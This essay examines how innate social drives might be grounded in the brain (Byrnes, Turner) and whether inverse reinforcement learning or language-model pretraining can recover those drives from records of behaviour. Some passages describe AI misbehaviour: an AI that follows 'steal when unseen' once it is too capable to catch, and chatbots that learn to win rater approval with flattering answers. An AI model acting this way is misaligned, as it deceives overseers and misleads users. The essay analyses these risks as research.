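The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how symbols inside a thinking system come to refer to things in the world. Byrnes uses the name for the narrower question of how innate circuits, whose layout is fixed, can respond to concepts that the brain learns only after birth. In his account, the cortex, the striatum and a few other areas start out nearly random and learn from experience. The hypothalamus and the brainstem, small regions deep in the brain,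 contain circuits that the genome lays out, including those behind the innate drives.

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of an online series Byrnes began in 2022, gives the example of being hurt when an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. On his account, the hurt comes from an innate circuit, but you had to learn everything you needed to understand the remark, including who Rita is and how people hint at things. Genes can't connect "the Rita neurons" to the circuit, because those neurons differ from person to person. Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't explain much either, because a learning process needs some signal of when its answer is right.

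In 2022, Turner argued from the same difficulty that the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes people afraid. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. Before training, they can't tell which parts of the network will come to represent trees, so they can't write a rule that checks how many trees the AI believes there are. Turner argued that the genome faces the same obstacle, because the brain learns the concept of death after the genome has laid out the innate circuits, and the concept doesn't form in a predictable place. Turner said the same of thoughts about family, status, cheating on a partner and being swindled.

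Genes can still attach a reaction to something with a fixed location, such as the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye, so an innate detector for cute faces is possible. Turner inferred that the genome can't directly specify most human values, and that people learn them with the help of fairly simple innate circuits.

One objection is that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner replied that the brains of people blind from birth develop very differently, yet blind people care about others too. A 2020 study weakens this reply. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues asked people who had been blind from birth to feel 3D-printed faces, and found activity in the same part of the cortex that responds to faces in sighted people. Some categories may therefore have a fairly predictable location in the brain, although a face is much simpler to detect than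 a swindler.

A stronger objection, from a commenter on Turner's argument, is that a crude innate detector only has to coincide with the right concept for a while. Geese learn to follow their mothers in something like this way. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object nearby and follows it from then on. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings have also followed boots and boxes. Byrnes suggests that a simple visual detector responds when something like a mother is in view, and that a second circuit uses this signal to learn what the object looks like. When the period ends, the second circuit stops learning. The gosling's innate urge to follow is now tied to an accurate picture of its own mother, although its genes don't encode her appearance.

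Another commenter pointed out that animals were regulating hunger, temperature and reproduction long before they had complex brains. Evolution could build motivation on the internal signals used for that regulation, instead of finding each goal among learned concepts. Turner accepted much of this but didn't see how it would make love for one's family easier to specify.

Turner's argument works well against the idea of a gene that detects thoughts of death. It doesn't rule out genes that guide learning so reliably that almost every normal child learns certain values, such as a fear of dying. Turner himself allows that the genome shapes adult concepts indirectly.

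### When a friend drops a pan on her foot

Yudkowsky explained sympathy to Alexander by saying that you wince when somebody drops a rock on their foot because evolution has added some "extremely simple circuits" to older machinery for predicting other people. Byrnes has tried to work out what such circuits might be. He published his hypothesis in 2024, and the latest version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* appeared as a preprint in May 2026. The hypothesis has four main ingredients: crude innate detectors, predictors that learn, involuntary attention, and a brief reading of what someone else seems to feel.

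Suppose you are cooking with a friend and she drops a heavy pan on her foot. Your reaction depends on what your brain learned from your own injuries years earlier. Each time you hurt yourself, innate circuits signaled displeasure while your cortex formed its own representation of being hurt. Byrnes proposes that the brain also contains many small "short-term predictors", each of which learns to forecast one innate signal from activity in the cortex, much as a spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam. One of your predictors has learned to forecast displeasure from the cortex's representation of being hurt. This does much to solve the grounding problem, because the cortex can store its idea of pain anywhere and the predictor's output still reaches the innate circuits along the same fixed path.

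When the pan falls, your friend cries out. Crude detectors in your brainstem respond to a human voice, face or way of moving, much as other detectors respond to a scuttling spider. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of your own species. A predictor learns to forecast this signal too, so on his account you would also react if your friend told you about the accident by text, without a face or voice.

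The detectors also redirect your attention, so you turn towards your friend and stop thinking about dinner. Byrnes believes that this involuntary attention controls what the brain learns. Someone who notices a spider while daydreaming about a holiday should come to associate the alarm with spiders, not holidays, so the brain drops the daydream first and updates its predictors afterwards. He also proposes that when a person catches your attention, you stop attending to signals from your own body for a fraction of a second.

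Normally, the part of the cortex that represents feelings has to match those bodily signals. When that constraint briefly lifts, it matches the rest of the scene instead, which is your friend clutching her foot. It therefore represents pain, and the predictor that learned from your own injuries predicts displeasure. The innate circuits now receive the signals for a person and for displeasure together, which in effect means "this person feels bad", without the genome having to describe feet, pans or friends.

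This would soon stop working if the predictor learned all the time. Your own foot is fine, so the predictor would learn that your friend's injuries don't cause you physical pain, and it would stop responding to them. Byrnes therefore proposes that this predictor learns only while you are attending to your own body. If Byrnes is right, sympathy that is only a by-product of predicting others, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, would fade during each person's life unless another mechanism protected it.

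What you feel next depends on two more innate quantities. One places the other person on a scale from friend to enemy. Your friend is at the friendly end, so her pain is unpleasant for you and you go to get some ice. The other is arousal, a momentary jolt that reflects how much is at stake and sets how strongly you react. You may like your neighbour and your boss equally but react more strongly when your boss is upset.

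Byrnes calls the brief, involuntary reading of another person's feeling a "transient empathetic simulation". He distinguishes it from ordinary empathy, which can take seconds and some effort, and in which you come to share the feeling. The brief reading can just as easily contribute to envy or spite.

### Sympathy, approval and their opposites

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you.

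| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they feel good, and bad when they feel bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when they are pleased with you, and bad when they are displeased |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they suffer, and bad when they are happy | Provocation Reward: it feels good to upset them |

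If you get the ice because seeing your friend in pain upsets you, that is Sympathy Reward. If she looks up gratefully and you feel good, that is Approval Reward. Approval Reward can also be unpleasant, as when she then notices that you had left the pan on the edge of the counter.

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward needs no extra mechanism to detect that another person's feeling is about you. The innate detectors respond most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or speaks to get your attention, and at those moments that person is nearly always thinking about you. Much of the circuit's reward therefore arrives when someone is pleased with you in particular, and you learn to want that. He hopes to explain compassion, the pursuit of status and much of the wish to follow norms with this one circuit.

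If one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, something must explain why some people have much more of one than the other. Byrnes proposes that people differ in what sets the circuit off. Someone who hardly reacts to a stranger passing by but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to seek approval. He suggests that many autistic people may show the opposite pattern because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. By the same reasoning, he predicts, though he says he hasn't checked, that thrill-seekers, whose arousal tends to be low, care more about status relative to compassion than other people do.

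A much simplified formula for the friend-or-enemy part is:

*R = R*ₒwₙ + *w* × *F*

Here *R*ₒwₙ is the reward from your own comfort, hunger and so on, *F* is how you think the other person feels, and *w* is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Suppose *w* is 0.6 and your friend's pain makes *F* equal to −5. If you do nothing, your reward is −3. If getting the ice takes effort that lowers your own reward by 1 but raises *F* to −2, your total reward is −1 − 1.2 = −2.2, so helping is better. For an enemy in the same pain, with *w* at −0.4, doing nothing gives you +2 and helping gives you −0.2.

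The formula also implies that ignoring your friend is more rewarding than helping her. The second term counts only while you are thinking about her, so your reward rises to 0 if you look away and think about something else. Byrnes acknowledges this and says that the real puzzle is why people don't always look away. He suggests that people enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate, that anxiety draws their attention back, and that love and other social drives play a part. So Sympathy Reward alone would not make someone reliably kind. People can also avoid the discomfort by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant or less than a person.

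### What brain research supports

Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and the brief reading of feelings. He calls the specific circuits for compassion and approval "much more new and speculative". He doesn't know which neurons would represent friend and enemy, and he guesses that the signal for thinking of another person comes from the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus.

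There is good evidence that the hypothalamus contains some social drives, at least in mice. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues identified neurons in the preoptic area that become active when mice care for pups. Mice that lost these neurons became poor parents. Virgin males normally attack pups, but groomed them when the researchers activated the same neurons. In 2025, Ding Liu, Dulac and colleagues found two other groups of neurons in the same area. One was active while a mouse was isolated, and the other when it rejoined its companions. Together they seem to regulate the need for company much as other circuits regulate hunger. The mice had to touch other mice to satisfy that need.

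In a 2023 study cited by Asterisk, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if those areas hold many specialised circuits while the cortex repeats a general design. But the hypothalamus also controls hormones, body temperature and much else, so the variety of its cells is weak evidence about social drives in particular.

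Songbirds provide better evidence that innate rewards can depend on learned content. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it for weeks. Some of its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. These signals fade when the bird sings to a potential mate. The bird's genome doesn't contain the song, so its innate reward system must have some access to the memory of it. This shows that brains can solve a grounding problem, but it doesn't show that people solve theirs the way Byrnes proposes.

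The step from social drives in general to a circuit that reads other people's feelings has the least support. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats free trapped strangers of a strain they have lived with, but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped that strain and not their own. The experiment fits a friend-or-enemy setting that depends on experience, but Byrnes concedes that it doesn't require his circuit, since rats might simply find certain squeaks rewarding or unpleasant. In 2025, Li Zhang and colleagues found that mice paw at unconscious companions and pull on their tongues, which opens the airway and speeds recovery. An unconscious mouse shows no feelings to read, so this behaviour probably has a more direct trigger.

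Evidence from people is scarce, partly because the hypothalamus is too small for ordinary brain scanners to show readily, according to a researcher in an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. Byrnes supports his proposal partly by saying that he can't think of another way to build most social drives under his model of the brain. That argument depends on the model, which assumes that the cortex starts out nearly random. Zador, by contrast, argues that animals are born with highly structured brains, and suggests that people may inherit scaffolding for recognising faces and learning language. The more structure the cortex inherits, the easier the grounding problem becomes, and the less need there is for a solution as elaborate as Byrnes's.

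As a direct test, Byrnes suggests that researchers locate an innate face detector in the brainstem, trace which cells it sends signals to, and study those cells one group at a time. He also thinks a complete wiring map of a mouse brain could arrive within years, which would make such searches much faster.

### How complicated the drives are

Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that a reasonably full description of what the human hypothalamus does would take a few thousand lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), covering hunger, growth and body temperature as well as the social drives. Five thousand lines of 40 characters come to 200 kilobytes, less than 3% of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes. The genome is therefore large enough for the guess to be true, but its size isn't evidence that the guess is right.

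Pope also thinks that the way people form values is not very complex. He thinks evolution gave people a general learning process and biased it towards what mattered to their ancestors, and that this process has much in common with current deep learning. Yudkowsky considers the circuits for wincing at another's pain extremely simple. But when Alexander asked whether concern for others' pain comes from basic settings, such as how many neurons each neuron connects to, he answered "Ultimately yes, but not in a simple way". He also stressed that people's moral equipment reflects a complicated past, in which reputations were unreliable and people kept getting better at lying as others got better at catching lies.

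Some of this disagreement is about what to count. A cook can follow the instruction "make a white sauce", but a beginner would need a page of steps. Byrnes's circuit looks short because it relies on a brain that has already learned what people are like and how they feel. Yudkowsky's "earlier machinery" has the same role in his account. The two could therefore agree that evolution added only a little for sympathy but disagree about how much else a system would need for that addition to work.

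A complicated evolutionary history can also produce a simple result. Selection may have needed millions of lives to settle how strongly people react to a friend's pain, but the outcome could be a few connections and some numbers. If so, researchers might recover the drives from living brains without any record of the lives that shaped those drives. Premise 3 would remain true, but the part missing from the training data might be small, and developers could get it from neuroscience. This is much less plausible if there are dozens of interacting social drives. Byrnes has sketched only a few and says that a much larger collection still has to be worked out.

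Alexander asked Yudkowsky why researchers couldn't observe how evolution implemented human morality and then build AIs the same way. Yudkowsky said he thought he already understood why children learn "don't steal", but that this didn't solve his problems because gradient descent on a huge network would still not produce anything like an evolved human. His objection is about whether developers could use these drives in an AI, and it doesn't address whether neuroscientists can find them.

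## Why records of behaviour do not reveal the drives behind it

Neuroscientists can search for social drives in living brains, but a model is trained only on records of behaviour. Premise 3 of the argument is that these records contain neither the drives nor the selection that produced them. This is nearly true, but some gaps in the records matter much more than others.

### What the record leaves out

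Nobody recorded which of our distant ancestors shared food, which cheated, or how many children each left, and that information can't be recovered. The loss may not matter much, because much of what selection passed on to living people is recorded in the human genome, which has been in public databases for more than twenty years. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned to predict DNA from about 9 trillion base pairs, including human DNA. Premise 3 therefore needs a small correction, since the genetic instructions for the drives are in a dataset. But nobody knows how to read a drive from them, because it takes a growing embryo to turn the instructions into a brain.

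A more serious omission is the reward signals inside people. A video of someone helping a friend up after a fall shows the fall and the help, but not what in the helper's brain made helping worthwhile. This is one way to read Yudkowsky's remark, in his chat with Alexander, that what a person sees in a lifetime "ain't even formatted right for gradient descent". A network could learn to predict the next second of a child's life, much as a language model predicts the next word. But to learn what to *do*, it would need something to score its actions, as a child's innate drives do.

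Most of childhood is missing too, though mainly because few people have tried to record it. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a head camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. About 1% of his waking hours was enough for the model to match some words to the right pictures. Deb Roy, an MIT researcher, had earlier used cameras in his house to record about 90,000 hours of video of his son's first three years. Better recordings would fill much of this gap, but they would still show only what a child sees, hears and does.

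The record contains an enormous amount of behaviour, along with people's own accounts of how they felt. The drives helped to produce both. Whether an observer can infer the drives from the record depends on how many different drives would have produced the same record.

### Three rules that fit one childhood

Alexander's young thief shows the difficulty on a small scale. Call "never steal" rule A and "steal when unseen" rule B. To compare them, treat each as a prediction about punishment. Under rule A, stealing leads to punishment whether or not the child thinks anyone is looking. Under rule B, it leads to punishment only when someone is looking, and the child can tell when that is. Bayes' rule gives the right way to update on evidence:

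odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence under A ÷ its probability under B)

Suppose the child starts out thinking rule B is four times as likely as rule A, so the odds of A to B are 1 to 4. Its parents then watch it on 1,000 occasions, punishing it when it steals and leaving it alone when it doesn't. Both rules predict these responses equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 each time and the odds stay at 1 to 4, where the child's inductive bias set them. Another million occasions would not change them. An AI that learned only from footage of people who knew they were on camera would be in the same position.

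The clumsy child in Alexander's alternative story gets different evidence: it takes a cookie when it thinks nobody can see, and its parents punish it anyway. Suppose this punishment has a probability of 0.9 under rule A and 0.1 under rule B. One such case multiplies the odds by 9, and three multiply them by 729. The odds are now 729 to 4, or about 182 to 1, in favour of "never steal". If the numbers are anything like this, a few failed thefts can overcome a strong bias the other way.

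But the child could learn other rules, such as rule C, "I misjudge when I am seen". Under rule C, as under rule B, parents punish only the thefts they notice, but the child is bad at telling when they will notice. Rule C therefore gives each of the three punishments a probability of 0.9, as rule A does, so the punishments don't change the odds between A and C.

| | Punishment for a theft the parents watch | Punishment for a theft the child thinks is unseen | Behaviour once the child can reliably tell |
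|---|---|---|---|
| A: never steal | Expected | Expected | Doesn't steal |
| B: steal when unseen | Expected | Not expected | Steals when unseen |
| C: I misjudge when I am seen | Expected | Expected | Steals when unseen |

A five-year-old who believes rule C acts like one who believes rule A, because never stealing is the safe choice for anyone who can't tell when they are being watched. The two rules lead to different behaviour only when the child gets better at hiding or, in the case that worries Yudkowsky, when an AI becomes too capable for anyone to catch.

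More experience could distinguish the two rules, since under rule C punishments become rarer as the thief becomes more skilful. But a child who has given up stealing never gets that experience. Yudkowsky suggested later in the chat that many habits may last because people who have learned that something hurts stop trying it, so they don't find out if it stops hurting. This might keep some people honest by accident. It is less likely to work for a system trained over millions of trials with some randomness in its choices, because those choices will keep including thefts that nobody notices.

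Even rule A, as stated here, is only a belief that theft never pays, not an internalised norm. A learner cannot infer from any number of punishments that it ought not to steal even when theft would pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar ambiguity in chatbots in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the online material for their book. They argue that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" fit the training data equally well. The data may sometimes favour the second rule, because raters who approve of flattering but harmful answers provide evidence for it. If such an approval has a probability of 0.9 under the second rule and 0.1 under the first, three of them favour the second by 729 to 1.

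### Working backwards from actions to rewards

Engineers meet the same problem when they want a machine to work out people's goals by watching them. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to produce behaviour, while *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain behaviour already observed. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave some of the first methods for doing this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped it would help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists identify the goals of natural systems.

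The main obstacle Ng and Russell faced in inferring rewards from behaviour was what they called degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if every action earns a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal. They suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This is sensible, but it is an inductive bias that they supplied, and many other reward functions would fit the data just as well.

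A year earlier, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described a more subtle kind of ambiguity in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any reward function *R* and change it as follows:

*R*′(*s*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the situation before an action and *s*′ the situation after it. Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The change never affects which course of action is best. The number Φ gives a situation is added on entering it and subtracted on leaving it, so over time only the number for the starting situation is left, and no action can alter that.

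Suppose you get a reward of 10 when ice relieves the pain of the friend who dropped a pan on her foot, and γ is 0.9. You take the ice out of the freezer in one step and put it on her foot in the next, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now let Φ be 10 when you have the ice in your hand and 0 otherwise. Under the new reward function, you get 0.9 × 10 = 9 for taking out the ice and 10 − 10 = 0 for relieving her pain. The plan is still worth 9 and you act the same way, but you now enjoy taking out the ice and get nothing from your friend's relief. Putting the ice back gives you −10, so you can't gain by taking it out over and over. A record of your actions would therefore fit both someone with Sympathy Reward and someone without it.

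In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch calculated how much of a person's reward function stays unknown even with unlimited footage of their behaviour. They assumed that people usually take the best action but sometimes take others, and that worse mistakes are rarer. With *n* situations and *k* possible actions in each, the reward function consists of *n* × *k* numbers, one for each action in each situation. How often someone takes each action gives only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the frequencies in each situation must add up to 1. With ten situations and four actions, an observer can therefore determine only 30 of the 40 numbers. The other ten concern how good it is to be in each situation, which the observer can't separate from the immediate reward for acting. Economists reached a similar result independently, which *A Lecture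 Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

While circumstances stay the same, all the candidates predict the same actions, so the differences between them don't matter. But suppose the freezer is empty. If you want your friend to feel better, you try the cold tap instead. An observer who had assigned the reward of 9 to opening the freezer would expect you to keep opening it.

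### A reward and its opposite

These results assume that the observer knows how people turn their goals into actions. But real people systematically procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore divides a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner, which includes all the person's biases, turns *R* into actions, and the observer sees only those actions.

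A rational person who gets a reward of +10 from a friend's relief will fetch ice when the friend is hurt, and so will a person who gets −10 from it but always chooses what is worst by their own standards. A rational agent with reward *R* and an anti-rational agent with reward −*R* act alike in every environment, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them for longer or in more places.

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists normally do, does not rule out the anti-rational helper, however contrived it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this preference, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning the rational helper into the anti-rational one takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. Some strange explanations are even shorter than the sensible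 one. For example, the planner could ignore rewards and just contain everything the person does, with every reward set to zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible explanation is longer because it must describe each human bias in detail. In one experiment, people were willing to pay more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to get differences like this right. They give only informal arguments that the sensible explanation is longer, and state it as a conjecture.

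They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone. Since people often agree about what others want, they must share some such assumptions. If Byrnes is right that people read each other's feelings with predictors trained on their own feelings, those predictors could supply some of the assumptions, and a language model would have to get them from somewhere else.

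The argument about simplicity may be too strong, because it would also imply that physicists cannot find laws of nature. Someone could divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in ridiculous ways too, such as having no laws and putting the entire history into the starting conditions. Physicists have still found laws. They may also be relying on assumptions beyond simplicity, but if so, needing such assumptions is no special obstacle to understanding people.

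The result is also less of a problem for finding social drives than for deciding what people "really" want. A drive is a physical circuit, and whether certain neurons respond to a companion's distress and change what an animal learns is a question of fact. Whether to call their signal positive or negative is partly a matter of convention, since a negated reward and a planner that minimises it can describe the same circuit. The danger comes from separating the reward from its planner and giving it to a more capable one, which is often the purpose of inverse reinforcement learning. A competent AI that maximised −*R* would work hard to keep your friend in pain. A system that copies people's actions directly doesn't need to separate the two, though that doesn't settle whether it can do without the drives.

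### Watching people in more situations

If the observer knows how people plan, more varied observations help a great deal. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh set aside harmless ambiguities, such as doubling every reward. They showed that an observer who can place someone in any environment can remove the rest using a number of environments that grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of situations and ε is the acceptable error. With an error of 0.001, going from a thousand situations to a million raises the number of environments needed by half.

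Cao and colleagues showed that an observer can typically recover the reward function up to a constant by watching behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or by watching two people who have the same rewards but discount the future differently. Suppose that getting the ice takes effort worth 6. With γ at 0.9, the person who wants to relieve their friend's pain expects −6 + 9 = 3, and so does the person who enjoys handling ice. With γ at 0.5, the friend's relief is worth only 5 in advance, so the caring person expects −1 and doesn't get the ice. The person who enjoys handling ice gets their reward immediately, so they still expect 3 and go to the freezer. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and finds that some ambiguity remains whichever ones the observer chooses.

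These theorems are hard to apply to people because they require either two people with exactly the same reward function or one person whose rewards don't change between environments. But people differ in how strongly they react to others, and experience changes whom they count as a friend.

People also act on beliefs that the observer can't see. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review covering economics and machine learning, explains that behaviour can't reveal both preferences and beliefs without further assumptions. If researchers can assume what someone wants, for example that a player serving in a game wants to win it, they can work out what the person believes. With theft, both the preferences and the beliefs are unknown. Someone who leaves the cookies alone may not want to steal, as under rule A, or may think somebody could be watching, as under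 rule C.

The review suggests that experiments can help by showing how people's behaviour changes across environments. To separate rule A from rule B, researchers need to see what people do when they think nobody is checking. In 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues reported handing in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. About 40% of the employees who received an empty wallet contacted its owner, compared with 51% of those who received one containing about $13. Under rule B, employees should have been less likely to report the wallets with money, because they had more to gain by keeping them. The study doesn't rule out rule C, because the employees couldn't be certain that nobody would find out. Still, it shows that the record can contain much better evidence than a thousand observations of watched cookies.

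Lapses are also informative. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone gradually learn what to do. If the observer can assume only that the person ends up acting well, they can learn which action the person prefers but not how the other actions compare. Someone who always takes the same action may hate all the alternatives or may not care which action they take.

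The observer can learn far more about a person's drives if the person sometimes makes mistakes, and makes serious ones less often than minor ones. In the simplest version of this model, the difference in reward between two actions is the logarithm of how many times more often the person takes the better one. Someone who helps nine times out of ten values helping over not helping by ln 9, or about 2.2, while someone who helps 99 times out of 100 values it by about 4.6. Removing all bad behaviour from a dataset might therefore leave less evidence of people's drives.

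Another way to narrow the possibilities is to study people whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning from such cases how goals lead to behaviour, instead of assuming that people are nearly rational. An experimenter could record the typical mistakes of volunteers who were asked to collect only blue blocks, then use that record to help infer other people's goals from their behaviour. The method should work well for tasks that researchers can assign. But they can't assign somebody a known amount of compassion, so they have no examples to show how compassion affects behaviour.

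Developers face the same limits when they judge a trained model by its behaviour in tests. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in ordinary patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two accounts of the disease fit all the earlier data. Under one, the new treatment would help 80% of these patients and the old one 20%, while under the other, the new treatment would help 40% and the old one 80%. An observer who doesn't know which account the AI has learned can't predict what it will prescribe, even if its only goal is for patients to recover.

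Testing the AI in more environments narrows the range of things it might do, but that range is wider if the AI has learned a goal that is merely correlated with recovery. If nobody knows how its goal relates to recovery, nobody can use its past behaviour to rule out any choice in the new setting.

### Recording more than behaviour

Different kinds of data can each remove ambiguities that the others leave, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) provides a general way to compare them. For social drives, the most plentiful additional data are people's statements about their feelings. Someone may write in a diary that they would feel terrible about stealing even if nobody knew, which is the difference between rule A and rule B. But writing is also behaviour, and a person who follows rule B has good reason to write the same sentence if others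 might read it.

Honest people can be wrong about their own motives. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned its position. People are probably better at reporting that they feel guilty than at explaining what caused the guilt. If so, self-reports are good evidence that people have social drives but much weaker evidence about how those drives work.

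Researchers can also try to make people's answers easier to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) note that inferring a reward function from human preferences requires assuming a model of how people form them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, they tested whether they could get people to express preferences in the way the model assumes, instead of improving the model. This could make ratings more useful for a well-defined task, but people need to know what to judge, which is hard to specify for drives whose triggers nobody has worked out.

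Bodily reactions come closer to the missing reward signals. In 2019, Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor recorded people's pulse while they drove in a simulator, and trained a network to predict it from the view of the road. They used the network's predictions as an extra reward for a simulated car, which learned faster and had fewer collisions. So researchers can record an innate reaction and make it part of a reward function. Doing the same for moral feelings would be harder, because a racing heart before a theft could come from guilt or from fear of getting caught. Lie detectors have a similar weakness, since honest people can be nervous too.

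Brain recordings are more specific, and some developers already use them in training. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva reported in 2025 that speech models got better at tasks involving meaning after further training to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. However, that activity came from the cortex, not from the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places the drives and where scanning is much harder. Patrick Mineault and colleagues proposed in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) inferring from brain data what the brain's learning processes optimise, but this is still a research plan, not a dataset that developers can use.

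Even a complete recording of a brain would show researchers which cells were active and which connections changed, but they would still have to find out which signal corresponds to "this person feels bad". They would probably need to switch cells on and off, as Dulac's team did in mice, because this provides evidence that passive recording cannot.

### Not recorded, not identifiable and not learnable

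People who say that human drives are "not in the data" may mean that nobody *recorded* the drives, that the drives can't be *identified* from what people did record, or that a model can't *learn* them by training on those records. These claims are easy to confuse, but none of them implies the others.

Something that nobody has recorded can still be identified from its effects. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier worked out Neptune's position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, before anyone had recognised it as a planet. He could do this because the law of gravity left few other explanations. Nobody has a comparably exact law connecting social drives to behaviour, so a given behaviour has many more possible explanations.

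A learner can also acquire something that its data don't identify. The young thief's experience fits rule A and rule C equally well, but a child with the right inductive bias will still learn "never steal". Conversely, data can identify an answer that the learner can't find. A long encrypted message usually has only one key that turns it into sensible text, but finding that key may take more computing power than anyone has.

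Premise 3 is therefore mostly right about what people have recorded, and the results on inverse reinforcement learning show that much about the drives can't be identified from ordinary behaviour. Neither point establishes premise 4, that training on the data doesn't recreate the drives. A model trained on ambiguous records still learns to follow some rule, and which rule it learns depends on the inductive bias of its training.

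## What a model acquires by imitating human text

The people who wrote a language model's training data had social drives, but the model has none when pretraining begins. Even if premise 4 is right and training doesn't recreate those drives, the model might still learn much of the behaviour they produced in people, and that behaviour might be enough.

### Copying without wanting to copy

Training a model to predict "mat" after "the cat sat on the" also makes it more likely to *write* "mat" there, because it writes by sampling from its own predictions. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that brains do nothing like it.

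When you watch a friend take ice from the freezer, your brain gets better at predicting what you will see and hear. To do the same yourself, you have to send commands to your own muscles, and you can't observe anyone else's commands. You also need a reason. In Byrnes's example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. You have seen the same thing in both cases, but your social drives determine whether you copy it.

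Byrnes also imagines a person without social drives who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. This person learns from Ahmed that people who queue get ice cream, and may join the queue if they want some. But they don't pity Ahmed if he looks sad, and they don't want to fit in.

A pretrained model therefore doesn't need Approval Reward to learn good manners. Social drives led people to write letters of condolence, and a model can learn to write such letters without acquiring the drives. Byrnes thinks the writers' desires and beliefs should "come along for the ride", because they helped produce the text that the model copies. He also thinks that kindness in internet text is rarely a cover for later betrayal, so a model that copies the text should mostly copy kindness that lasts, though he expects reinforcement learning to erode it.

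Imitating human text can teach a model more than surface habits. Someone who wants to relieve a friend's pain and finds no ice in the freezer will try cold tap water instead. Text contains many examples of people improvising like this, so a model can predict it better by representing what the person is trying to achieve. But pretraining corrects only the words the model predicts, and Byrnes warns that a model may not generalise as a person would. Much of the text is also fiction or raw data rather than a record of how people behave.

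### How much of a model comes from pretraining

Byrnes estimates that imitation explains about 99% of the competent behaviour of current language models. He supports this with figures for how likely a model is to produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem, which he admits are guesses. One way to compare the stages of training is to count bits, where each bit is one doubling of the probability:

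bits gained = log₂(probability after ÷ probability before)

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof after it | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Training on problems with checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining contributes about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%, and all later training contributes about 8.

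The percentage depends heavily on the length of the proof. An untrained model chooses tokens, which are words or pieces of words, almost at random. If it has 100,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of producing a particular ten-token text is (10⁻⁵)¹⁰, or 10⁻⁵⁰. For a proof of 500 tokens, the starting probability would be 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰, and pretraining would account for 99.9% of the bits even if Byrnes's other figures stayed the same. Many of those bits come from learning to write readable mathematics, whether or not the proof is correct.

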